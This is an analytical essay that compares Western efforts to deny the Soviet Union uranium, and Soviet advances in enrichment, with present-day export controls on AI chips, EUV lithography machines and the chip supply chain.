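A lack of uranium probably delayed the Soviet bomb by between a few months and a year and a half. The delay could easily have been longer. With only Central Asian ore, the project would not have had enough uranium for its first two reactors until late 1948, and the test would have come in 1950 or later, unless the NKVD had sent even more people to the mines.

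### Why American officials expected a later bomb

Boris Chirkov, the director of Combine No. 6, recalled Stalin telling him that the Americans expected a Soviet bomb in 10 to 15 years and had based their strategy on that. Stalin thought he had about five years, and Kurchatov had assured the leadership that this was realistic if he could get uranium. Stalin was roughly right about the Americans, since the early US policy of containment rested on the assumption that a usable Soviet bomb was about a decade away, according to a foreword to Shamberg's paper.

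American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb somewhat sooner. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates of the Office of Reports and Estimates, the CIA's analytical branch. In October 1946 the office predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 its analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could build one before 1953. In July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

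Ore was central to these estimates. The analysts had at first hoped to follow the Soviet project through published research, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible. They turned to things that seemed measurable from outside, most obviously uranium. They took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys. British intelligence also relied mainly on uranium when it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

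Chemists can use very pure calcium to separate uranium metal from its ore. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works had begun making distilled calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January it was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Such a large amount had no plausible non-nuclear use. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's figures, and shipping documents later showed that three railway wagons of calcium had left for the uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow.

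The analysts calculated that this much calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In a June 1947 report, they accepted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a project of that size. They left their estimate of the ore unchanged.

Neither figure was accurate. Sixty tons a month is 720 a year, and the mines supplying the Soviet Union produced about 275 tonnes in 1947. But even the analysts' own numbers did not justify much confidence. They credited the Soviet Union with 514 tons of available uranium oxide, which contains about 435 tons of uranium, more than twice what its first two reactors used. Limited reserves are a reason to expect few bombs, but the analysts let them influence their estimate of when the first one would arrive. They also believed that the Soviet Union had made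 too little metal for more than a small pilot reactor. Even so, the same report gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date if everything went well for the Soviets. That date was only four months after the actual test, and later estimates moved away from January 1950.

In July 1948 the CIA told the president in a memorandum that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than previously thought. Six months later the agency reported that its information did not allow a new appraisal. After the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained that estimates of Soviet uranium had been based entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data.

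Groves's second argument, apart from ore, was that the Soviet Union had too little "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to get anywhere near repeating the Manhattan Project. He made it in a 1948 article quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History. The CIA's analysts similarly judged in March 1948 that a shortage of laboratory and experimental equipment, made worse by Western export restrictions, was holding back Soviet atomic plants.

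This second argument is much closer than the argument about ore to what people now say about chips, but it also failed. The Soviet Union had better physicists than Groves thought, and it knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked. It took equipment and specialists from Germany, including Nikolaus Riehl, whose team worked on making uranium metal at Elektrostal. It also had spies in the American project, although the CIA still believed in 1950 that the spying had not helped. In 1946 a Soviet publisher issued the American government's public account of how the bomb was made, printing 30,000 copies at five roubles each.

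Groves was partly right. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, according to Chernyshev's figures, and the United States had made about 950. Soviet enrichment plants were not yet producing bomb material. The Soviet Union was a long way from matching the Manhattan Project, but it needed only one working route to a bomb.

### How much of the delay was due to the Trust

The Trust did not prevent the Soviet bomb. The uranium shortage probably delayed it briefly, but the Trust was responsible for only part of that delay. The Soviet Union was already short of uranium in 1940, four years before the Trust existed, because it had mined so little. The purchasing commission failed to get the 10 to 15 tons it sought in August 1943, ten months before the Trust was created.

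Even if the United States and Britain had bought Congolese ore only to meet their own needs, they would have taken nearly all of it during the war, because the American project needed every tonne it could get. The policy of denial could therefore have made a difference of its own only after the war, when the Western programmes might have left some ore for other buyers. By then the German stocks were in Soviet hands and the Saxon mines were starting up. To get Congolese ore, the Soviet Union would also have needed a Belgian company to sell to it as the Cold War began.

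The effort to deny uranium may also have helped the Soviet Union slightly. The museum notes that Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who worked for Soviet intelligence, gave Moscow some of the Trust's information. Learning of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium would have confirmed how much the Americans valued it. But Soviet leaders already knew they were short of ore, so this probably changed little.

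If Chernyshev's figures are right, ore was no longer the main reason the Soviet Union had less plutonium than the United States by 1949, when it tested its first bomb. It had accumulated only a quarter as much natural uranium as the United States, but its supply for that year was 86% of the American one. The United States had four production reactors and had been running three of them since early 1945.

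The Trust may therefore have delayed the first Soviet bomb by several months or not at all. The uncertainty about every other cause of delay is larger than this possible effect.

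## Which part of bomb-making corresponds to an AI chip

The Trust tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium ore, which turned out to be one of the easier parts of a bomb programme for a large country to replace. That outcome is a good guide to chips only if a chip resembles ore. People who compare the two technologies often just say "uranium", but the word covers both ore and bomb-grade uranium, which is harder to obtain because it has to be made in an enormous factory.

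### Ore, bomb material and enrichment machines

If an AI chip corresponds to uranium ore, the argument from uranium to chips holds. Ore is a raw material found in many places, so a state that cannot buy it can look for it at home. Denial therefore makes the rival's programme more expensive and perhaps a little slower.

Enriched uranium and plutonium seem a better match for AI chips than uranium ore, because they are also hard to make. A state cannot mine them and needs an enrichment plant or a reactor to produce them. Refusing to sell them works well against a terrorist group or a small state that cannot build such a facility, but not against a state that can.

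The machines inside the enrichment plant can also be compared to ASML's lithography machines, their closest counterpart, since both turn a plentiful material into a scarce one. A state that cannot buy such machines has to learn to make them, and how long that takes depends on its engineers, its special materials and how much it can learn from abroad.

The right comparison depends partly on what counts as the end product. The enrichment machine corresponds to the lithography machine if the end product is the chip, and to the chip itself if the end product is the trained AI model.

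| Part of bomb-making | Counterpart if the chip is the end product | Counterpart if the model is the end product |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Silicon | Training data |
| Enrichment machine | Lithography machine | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Chip factory | Data centre |
| Enriched uranium | AI chip | Trained model |

The ore's counterparts in the two columns are silicon and data, not chips, and China can get both for itself.

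### How writers on AI policy draw the comparison

Sastry and colleagues nevertheless pair chips with uranium, and training with enrichment, in an appendix to their paper. They are mainly interested in how governments might keep track of chips, and the pairing makes sense for that purpose because chips and uranium are both physical, hard to produce and measurable. Uranium can be measured by its level of enrichment and chips by, for example, operations per watt. In a footnote they concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. The footnote's comparison is more useful for forecasting, because states have found it much easier to get uranium than to enrich it.

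The appendix also lists limits to the analogy. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials and inspectors cannot use radiation to detect or identify them as they can with uranium and plutonium, which makes chips easier to smuggle. Radiation detection would have made little difference to the Trust, whose main problem was ore that never crossed a border it could watch. The other serious limit is that trained models are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason to protect models well and to make rules before powerful ones are widely available.

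In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. They liken making chips to enriching uranium, and the amount of compute behind a model to the amount of fissile material in a bomb. They want sellers to apply for licences that record where each chip goes, and more inspectors to check that it stays there.

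Their proposal is mainly about "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, although one of their examples of smuggling is a shipment rerouted from Singapore to China. For great powers they rely mostly on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects. This division makes sense if chips are like enriched uranium. Governments have so far kept bomb material from terrorists, who cannot make it themselves. But the Soviet Union could, and China has far more industry than the Soviet Union had in 1945.

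Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts more weight on how few firms make chips. He cites the same counts of nuclear manufacturers as Sastry and colleagues. He adds that companies built the chip supply chain over decades, at a cost of trillions of dollars, and that several near-monopolies remain even though other firms have tried to compete. The nuclear counts cover the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, which is mainly equipment and special materials, so the comparison is between chipmaking and the equipment side of bomb-making, even though the diagram in the same paper pairs chips with uranium.

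Belfield also points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation is out of date within years or even months. Uranium doesn't become outdated, so the oxide that Soviet physicists found in Germany in 1945 was as useful a year later. A state that seized or smuggled a large stock of chips would have less time to use them before its rivals had much better ones. This is an advantage for anyone trying to deny chips, whichever part of bomb-making a chip resembles.

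Some scholars think it is unnecessary to find a close match. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that many use it in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. They use nuclear history as a source of vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of failed policies, and precedents for proposals that would otherwise sound extreme. She argues that a successful nuclear policy is also instructive if it would fail for AI because of some difference between the two technologies.

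This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it doesn't justify premise 3. Predicting that chip denial will erode because uranium denial did assumes that the same cause is at work in both, and that does require the two to be alike in the relevant respect. Hatz also reports other scholars' warning that nuclear history is a sample of one.

### Objections to comparing the two at all

Much of the published criticism, including Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), is aimed at plans for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Inspectors have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, which a government that simply refuses to sell does not have to do. An objection can therefore rule out inspection and still leave denial largely unaffected.

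Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz make an objection that does bear on denial, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning an input that its owners can reliably keep from others. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and neither is widely available. The nearest thing in AI is compute. Kahn and Horowitz accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate its production, but they give several reasons why this is not enough:

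- Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale in spite of the controls.
- The dominance of a few firms is temporary, since Chinese companies can in time copy what those firms do and have strong economic reasons to try.
- Know-how slightly below the best is already spreading quickly.
- Better algorithms can improve a model without better chips, and very large amounts of compute may stop producing breakthroughs.

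They describe the nuclear export regime as a cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

This argument is weakest in its account of nuclear technology. Kahn and Horowitz write in AI Frontiers that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", whereas technical knowledge can be copied indefinitely. But uranium is fairly common, and bomb material is scarce because making it takes skill and equipment. Advanced chips are scarce for the same reason. If a lead in skill and equipment is only temporary, then the nuclear powers' lead was temporary too, and the two technologies are more alike than Kahn and Horowitz allow. This objection does not affect their points about smuggling and algorithms, or their conclusion that export controls gain a limited period of time.

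Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, object that nuclear work has a sharp line between civil and military uses and that AI has none. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which partners get fuel for ordinary reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. An AI model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and it has no separate mode for the dangerous use.

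The line between peaceful and military uses is less sharp than this suggests, at least for enrichment. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that up to 1987 about a quarter of the work done by Soviet enrichment plants went into fuel for power stations and exports, while about two thirds of the same plants' work was available for weapons. Even bomb-grade uranium had peaceful uses, since the container ship *Sevmorput* and two icebreakers ran on uranium enriched to 90%. An inspector can at least measure the level of enrichment and ask questions when it is high, but nothing comparable separates a harmless AI model from a harmful one.

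The lack of a line between civilian and military uses mostly makes denial more burdensome, since the 2022 chip rules covered every customer in China, whatever the purpose. Klyman and Piliero themselves think that governments can control compute, because only a few countries make suitable chips, but they doubt that anyone can control a model once it exists.

A related objection is that chips have far more ordinary uses than uranium does. In large quantities, uranium has few uses besides bombs and electricity. A government can monitor the uranium in a power station without monitoring the households and factories that use the electricity. Chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so to make sure that nobody misuses them, a government would have to look into what a great many people and companies are computing, which would considerably reduce their privacy and freedom.

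One answer to the objection is that AI chips are a tiny part of the total. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. This helps with phones and laptops, but not with the hospitals, banks and universities that rely on AI data centres, which are the harder case. However, the objection is about supervising users, and a country that refuses to export chips does not have to supervise the customers it refuses.

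Because uranium and AI chips both have ordinary uses, denying them also has commercial effects. When the American government restricted uranium in 1943, it inconvenienced makers of glass and pottery. Keeping AI chips from China costs their sellers a huge market and gives Chinese companies a commercial reason, on top of any military one, to develop substitutes. No one in 1945 had a similar commercial reason to develop uranium mines for the Soviet Union.

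### How the Soviet Union learned to enrich uranium

If enrichment is a better counterpart to chips than ore is, the Soviet record on enrichment matters more than its record on mining. Soviet work on separating isotopes began during the war. Oleynikov mentions that Fritz Lange, a German physicist already in the country, was trying to do it with centrifuges. For industrial production, the project turned to gaseous diffusion, the American method of pumping uranium gas through porous membranes. Podvig counts four large enrichment plants, built between 1949 and 1963, which all started with diffusion.

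The principle is simple, but the engineering is very difficult. The gas is uranium hexafluoride, in which each uranium atom carries six fluorine atoms. A molecule with uranium-235 has a mass of 349 units, and one with uranium-238 has a mass of 352. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they get through the pores slightly more often. One pass raises the ratio of light to heavy molecules by at most a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Going from natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 means raising that ratio about 1,260-fold, which takes about 1,700 passes in ideal conditions (ln 1,260 ÷ ln 1.0043) and more in a real plant.

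Every stage needs a compressor and membranes with very fine, even pores. The gas attacks many metals and reacts with any moisture that leaks in. Small losses at each stage add up over such a long chain, and the first Soviet plant did not produce bomb-grade uranium when it started.

German specialists helped fix this problem. In the summer of 1945, British intelligence reported that Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, had flown to Moscow and that the chemist Adolf Thiessen was in a Soviet camp with 18 colleagues, waiting for transport to Russia. CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* credits Hertz with discovering the gaseous diffusion method. The two men and their groups worked at institutes near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea.

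The National Security Archive, a group that collects declassified documents, has published CIA reports on both institutes. At one, Thiessen's group developed a membrane backed with wire mesh, which the CIA ranked second in importance only to the German work on uranium metal at Elektrostal. The report on the other institute lists three contributions. Werner Schütze built an instrument for measuring the mix of isotopes, which met a "very urgent need" in controlling the plants. Another group devised a second type of membrane and a way to make more of them at higher quality. The third contribution was research on corrosion.

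Russian historians rate this help lower. Kruglov, in *Center 813 Producing 235U*, writes that foreign accounts obviously overestimate the German share. He notes that German reminiscences came out abroad in the 1970s, when Soviet specialists were not free to publish theirs. American intelligence had similarly biased sources, because it learned much of what it knew by questioning Germans who had returned from the Soviet Union and who knew their own work best. Oleynikov, a Russian weapons scientist, takes a middle position. In his view, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the Germans, but they sped up the work and helped most with enrichment.

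Spies also helped the Soviet project, though probably less with diffusion than with the design of the bomb. They could report that the Americans had chosen diffusion and that it worked, which could save the Soviets years of work on the wrong method. Stolen reports were less useful for manufacturing membranes in bulk, but the project had skilled foreigners in the Soviet Union to help with that.

Enrichment also changes how much the ore shortage mattered. By Podvig's assumptions, a diffusion plant left 0.3% uranium-235 in the uranium it discarded, so each kilogram of 90% uranium required about 220 kilograms of natural uranium ((90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3)). At his figure of 20 kilograms per warhead, that is 4.4 tonnes for a bomb, although early designs needed more. The first production reactor took 150 tonnes just to fill. The Soviet Union had mined nine tonnes at home by the end of 1945, which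 might have been enough for a bomb or two if it had had a working enrichment plant that year.

So the lack of equipment made the shortage of ore much worse than it need have been. The equipment problem also lasted longer, since diffusion was still giving trouble when uranium from eastern Europe was already plentiful. But the Soviet Union got its first bomb without solving that problem, by using plutonium made in a reactor. A state that can choose between two difficult routes is harder to stop than one with only one route, however scarce the equipment for each.

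The Soviet Union eventually mastered enrichment. It began replacing diffusion with centrifuges in 1964, and by 1988 it had made about 1,250 tonnes of 90% enriched uranium.

### Kemp on centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride at very high speed inside a tube. The heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones nearer the middle, where a pipe draws them off and passes them to the next machine. One centrifuge separates isotopes much better than one membrane, so a centrifuge plant needs far fewer stages and much less electricity. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) recounts that the United States led in centrifuge design before the war but dropped the immature technology in the middle of the Manhattan Project.

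Around 1960, the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to estimate how far centrifuges might spread. Its experts thought a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The commission's staff recommended secrecy and safeguards.

More than half a century later, R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, checked such expectations against what states had done. He studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states can build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could keep from them. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, more than a dozen countries developed the technology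 independently.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as writing that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. By contrast, the wartime American diffusion plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

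Centrifuges became easier to build mostly because the general level of engineering rose. In the 1950s, building one required state-of-the-art manufacturing tools. By the 1970s and 1980s, ordinary industry had caught up, and the barrier slowly disappeared even though the controls stayed in place. MIT News quotes Kemp as saying that "half-century-old technology controls cannot possibly hold up forever".

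Iraq began work on centrifuges in 1987 with an old, inefficient American design that was publicly available. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that by early 1988 Iraq was having trouble making the parts and running its test machines, and that a German firm became one of its main sources of help. Iran's programme had been running secretly for more than 15 years by early 2003, when the country confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* notes that the programme started with foreign blueprints and components.

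Kemp explains the failures by arguing that a state has to know how to run a research programme, and he thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. A state that bought a design abroad might also have managed without it. Still, some of the countries that most wanted a bomb struggled, so his conclusion is less clear-cut than the phrase "nearly all states" suggests. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls Kemp's article well researched but doubts that it will settle an argument that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

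If Kemp is right, the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence that export controls work. Most of the countries that could build a bomb chose not to. He attributes this to their ties with countries such as the United States, the lack of a pressing threat, and general disapproval of nuclear weapons. None of these is likely to stop China from building advanced AI. The Chinese government wants the technology, and so do Chinese companies and most of their customers.

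### Whether a centrifuge is a fair measure of an EUV machine

Kemp's history is bad news for the denial of chips if an EUV machine is as easy to build as a centrifuge. There are good reasons to think it is much harder, the most obvious being the number of people involved.

A crude centrifuge produces the same enriched uranium as a good one, only more slowly. Nuclear engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and Podvig's totals imply about 210 of them per kilogram of bomb-grade uranium, or roughly 4,200 for a warhead. Early European centrifuges managed one unit a year or less, and the best modern ones approach 100, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. One bomb a year therefore takes at least 4,200 early machines or about 42 of the best. A worse lithography machine, by contrast, generally prints coarser patterns, and the chip made with it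 is slower or uses more power for the same work.

The amount needed also differs greatly. A country that wants a few bombs needs only a few thousand simple machines. Belfield expects that a leading training run in 2030 could require tens of millions of chips of the kind Nvidia sold in 2023. To supply them, a factory has to run around the clock at a high yield, so a prototype that prints a fine line once in a laboratory is still far from useful.

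The standard for chipmaking equipment also keeps rising. The basic centrifuge of the 1960s is still good enough for a bomb, so the rest of the world had several decades to catch up with it. If a Chinese firm matched today's EUV machines in ten years, ASML might have better ones by then. The general progress in engineering that made centrifuges easy to build will presumably make today's EUV machines easier to copy too, but this took about 20 years for the centrifuge, which is a much simpler device.

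The programmes Kemp studied, however, were mostly small, and many belonged to countries with modest industries. China can put tens of thousands of engineers and a large part of a national budget into the problem. The Soviet diffusion plants, which were close to the limits of engineering in their day, may be a fairer measure of what it can do. The Soviet Union got them working within a few years of the war, with foreign specialists, stolen information and very little regard for cost. But it was copying a method that was no longer developing quickly, and it did not need to sell the product at a profit.

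China also does not have to start with EUV. Its closest equivalent to a basic centrifuge is the older DUV machine, used with multiple patterning. The analogy with Kemp's centrifuges holds to the extent that many chips made this way can do the work of fewer, better ones.

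## Why advanced chips depend on so few firms

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is a larger share than the 97% of uranium output that Groves reported in 1945, but both figures show only who is selling at the moment. How much each one matters depends on what a country would have to do to manage without the seller.

### Four tests of a chokepoint

Four tests help to judge how tight a chokepoint is:

- Suppliers: how many firms sell the product now?
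- Substitutes: would something else do the job tolerably well?
- Replication: how much time and money would a newcomer need to make the product?
- Service: does the buyer keep needing parts, repairs and engineers after delivery?

The number of suppliers doesn't show how hard a product is to make. A product may have a single supplier because nobody else can make it, or because the market is too small to support two. Over a long denial, the difficulty of copying a product matters most, since a state that can neither buy it nor find a substitute will try to build it. The need for service matters for goods the rival already owns. Nobody could disable the uranium that left Denver in 1943, but a machine that regularly needs new parts gives its maker some hold over the owner long after the sale.

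Lithography comes out tightest on these tests, and the reasons have a lot to do with how an EUV machine works.

### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

No ordinary lamp or laser gives enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so ASML makes the light from tin. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes the method. A generator shoots out droplets of molten tin, each about 25 microns across, at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens a droplet. A much stronger pulse then turns the flattened droplet into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma emits EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only 1.4 millimetres apart (70 metres ÷ 50,000).

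The second pulse knocks up to 13 electrons off a tin atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. ASML gives the plasma's temperature as about 500,000 kelvin, while World of Photonics, a laser trade fair, gives 220,000°C. Both figures are far hotter than the surface of the sun. Only about 1% of the laser's power becomes EUV light. World of Photonics puts the laser's power at 30 kilowatts, and IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* puts the EUV output of current machines at somewhat above 250 watts.

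The next difficulty is getting the light to the wafer. Every gas absorbs EUV strongly, so the whole path has to be close to a vacuum. Glass is opaque at this wavelength, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. A collector shaped like the inside of a headlight gathers the light, and mirrors with many thin coatings reflect the 13.5-nanometre part and little of the rest. Even a very good mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the EUV light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). This is why engineers have worked so hard to make the source more powerful.

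The mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, is itself a mirror. Light bounces off it, and further mirrors shrink the image and focus it on a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. After each exposure, a stage moves the wafer to the next position. ASML's current standard machine processes 220 wafers an hour. Each layer has to align with the layers beneath it, and a line whose edge is slightly out of place can ruin the chip.

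The factory then etches the pattern into the wafer, adds new material and starts on the next layer. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps, which can take six months.

### The resolution rule

The fineness of the pattern follows a simple rule:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern of lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k covers everything else that engineers can adjust, such as the angle of the light and the chemistry of the film. With typical values, the rule gives:

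- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres
- EUV: 0.35 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 14 nanometres

EUV light has a wavelength about 14 times shorter than the light in the older immersion machines, but it prints lines only 2.8 times finer. The older machines make up much of the difference because a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer (the "immersion") raises the numerical aperture well above anything that mirrors in a vacuum have reached, and because engineers have had decades to reduce k. Since the 2.8-fold improvement applies in both directions on the wafer, one EUV exposure can still print nearly eight times as many features in the same area.

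DUV is also close to its limit. A regular pattern splits the light into several beams, and the lens has to catch at least two of them to form an image. This requirement keeps k from falling below 0.25 in a single exposure, so immersion DUV cannot go below about 36 nanometres (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35). A foundry that wants finer lines from DUV has to use multiple patterning. EUV has more room to improve. ASML's newest machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55, which gives about 9 nanometres at a k of about 0.37, and the company expects chipmakers to start using them for volume production in 2027.

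None of these figures matches the "2-nanometre" label that firms put on their latest chips, because such labels name generations of manufacturing and no longer measure anything on the chip.

### The firms behind the machine

ASML has competitors in DUV, mainly Canon and Nikon of Japan, but none in EUV. It also depends on sole suppliers. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is its only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and ASML would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not deliver for a long period.

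Another German firm, Trumpf, supplies the laser. Its *Flashes of light in a vacuum* describes a one-of-a-kind system that strengthens the beam in five stages, and says that making EUV light without a laser would take a particle accelerator the size of a football pitch. Trumpf is advertising its own product, but an accelerator that size would be hard to fit into a chip factory. The newspaper Korea JoongAng Daily names Cymer, an American firm that ASML has owned since 2013, as the developer of the light source.

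Even ASML cannot get these parts as fast as it would like. At the end of 2025 it had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than a year's sales. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML can raise production only gradually, largely because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. ASML has plenty of money and its suppliers' full cooperation but still has to wait for mirrors and lasers, so price alone does not explain the shortage.

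Development took more than 30 years. Researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first images with this kind of light in the mid-1980s. In 2013 ASML introduced the machines its customers now use widely, and in 2018 it shipped the first one intended for high-volume manufacturing.

A follower would not need to repeat all of that. Much of the time went into finding a strong enough light source, and anyone starting now knows that tin droplets and a double laser pulse will work, just as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would. The time ASML takes when it already knows the principle may be a better guide. It took five years to get from the 2013 machines to one fit for volume production. The version with the larger aperture took almost ten years to reach full specification at the first customer, although ASML started with a working EUV machine and all the necessary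 suppliers. Both periods make a copy within two or three years look unlikely, though neither is a forecast for another firm.

### Why the know-how is hard to copy

A rival that took apart one of ASML's EUV machines would learn its layout and could measure every component. But about 80% of ASML's bill of materials comes from outside the company, which has 5,100 suppliers in all. Many of them presumably sell ordinary things that the rival could buy too. Parts like the mirrors would be harder to copy, because measuring a mirror shows how smooth it is but not how Zeiss polished it.

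Some of the knowledge behind lithography machines isn't written down even inside ASML. The company introduced the PAS 5500 in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product, partly because the engineers who understood it were retiring. An outsider copying a far more complicated machine has neither the original drawings nor former colleagues to call. Still, ASML's engineers seem to be succeeding, so reverse engineering is possible given enough time.

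Engineers who can do this work are scarce. ASML says that it can rarely hire them from other industries and has to train its own, and that the training takes longer as the machines get more complicated. A rival can try to recruit people who are already trained, much as the Soviet Union took on Riehl and Hertz. It can also steal, and ASML acknowledges that outsiders and employees have taken its intellectual property. Stolen files would help most with the design and software, and less with making thousands of parts work together continuously.

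The machines also improve because customers use them. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that continuous customer feedback is essential to developing the technology. A chipmaker that runs a machine around the clock finds faults that laboratory tests would not reveal, and ASML corrects them in the next version or in an upgrade. ASML's current standard EUV machine prints 37% more wafers an hour than the previous model, and the energy needed per wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018.

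A new toolmaker normally has trouble getting into this cycle, because no chipmaker wants to test an unreliable machine when it can buy a good one. The controls remove that obstacle in China, because a foundry that cannot buy from ASML has a strong reason to put up with a poor domestic machine and help its maker improve it. So although the controls withhold ASML's experience from Chinese toolmakers, they also give them customers to learn from.

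ASML also services the machines in its customers' factories. This work, including upgrades, brought in €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026 would cut off maintenance and spare parts for about 1,400 ASML machines in China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so such a cutoff would test customers' dependence on its service only for DUV machines. It is uncertain how much damage the cutoff would do. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold over the past 30 years are still in use, so they last a long time with proper care, and ASML lists as a business risk that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find another firm to do it.

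### Manufacturing, memory, packaging and design

The other steps in making an AI chip are also concentrated, but less tightly than EUV.

TSMC is well ahead in manufacturing. It took 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026), up from 68% at the beginning of 2025. Samsung had 6% and SMIC 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% for the second quarter.

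These percentages cover all contract chipmaking, including simple chips from old production lines, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher. How dominant TSMC appears also depends on which companies are counted. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects it to have just 44% this year of a broader market that includes companies that manufacture their own chip designs.

Market share also differs from capability. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC had any. Three firms can therefore manufacture at the leading edge. But Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung still has to raise its yield before it can win many advanced orders, so a firm can reach a new generation first and still make too few working chips. TrendForce reports that TSMC's lines for AI processors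 are fully booked, so TSMC cannot easily take on more work.

Samsung and Intel have each made chips for decades, and they buy EUV machines from the same company that supplies TSMC. A newcomer without those machines would have to make equally advanced chips by other means, which none of the three has had to do. The chokepoint in manufacturing therefore comes partly from the one in lithography, and the rest comes from the practice needed to get good yields.

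Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. Samsung's share had more than doubled from 15% a year earlier, but no new firm had entered the market. HBM should still be easier to replicate than lithography, because it consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, which several other companies make. One of them, China's CXMT, already has 10% of the DRAM market. Buyers can also use ordinary memory instead of HBM if they accept that the processor will spend more of its time waiting for data.

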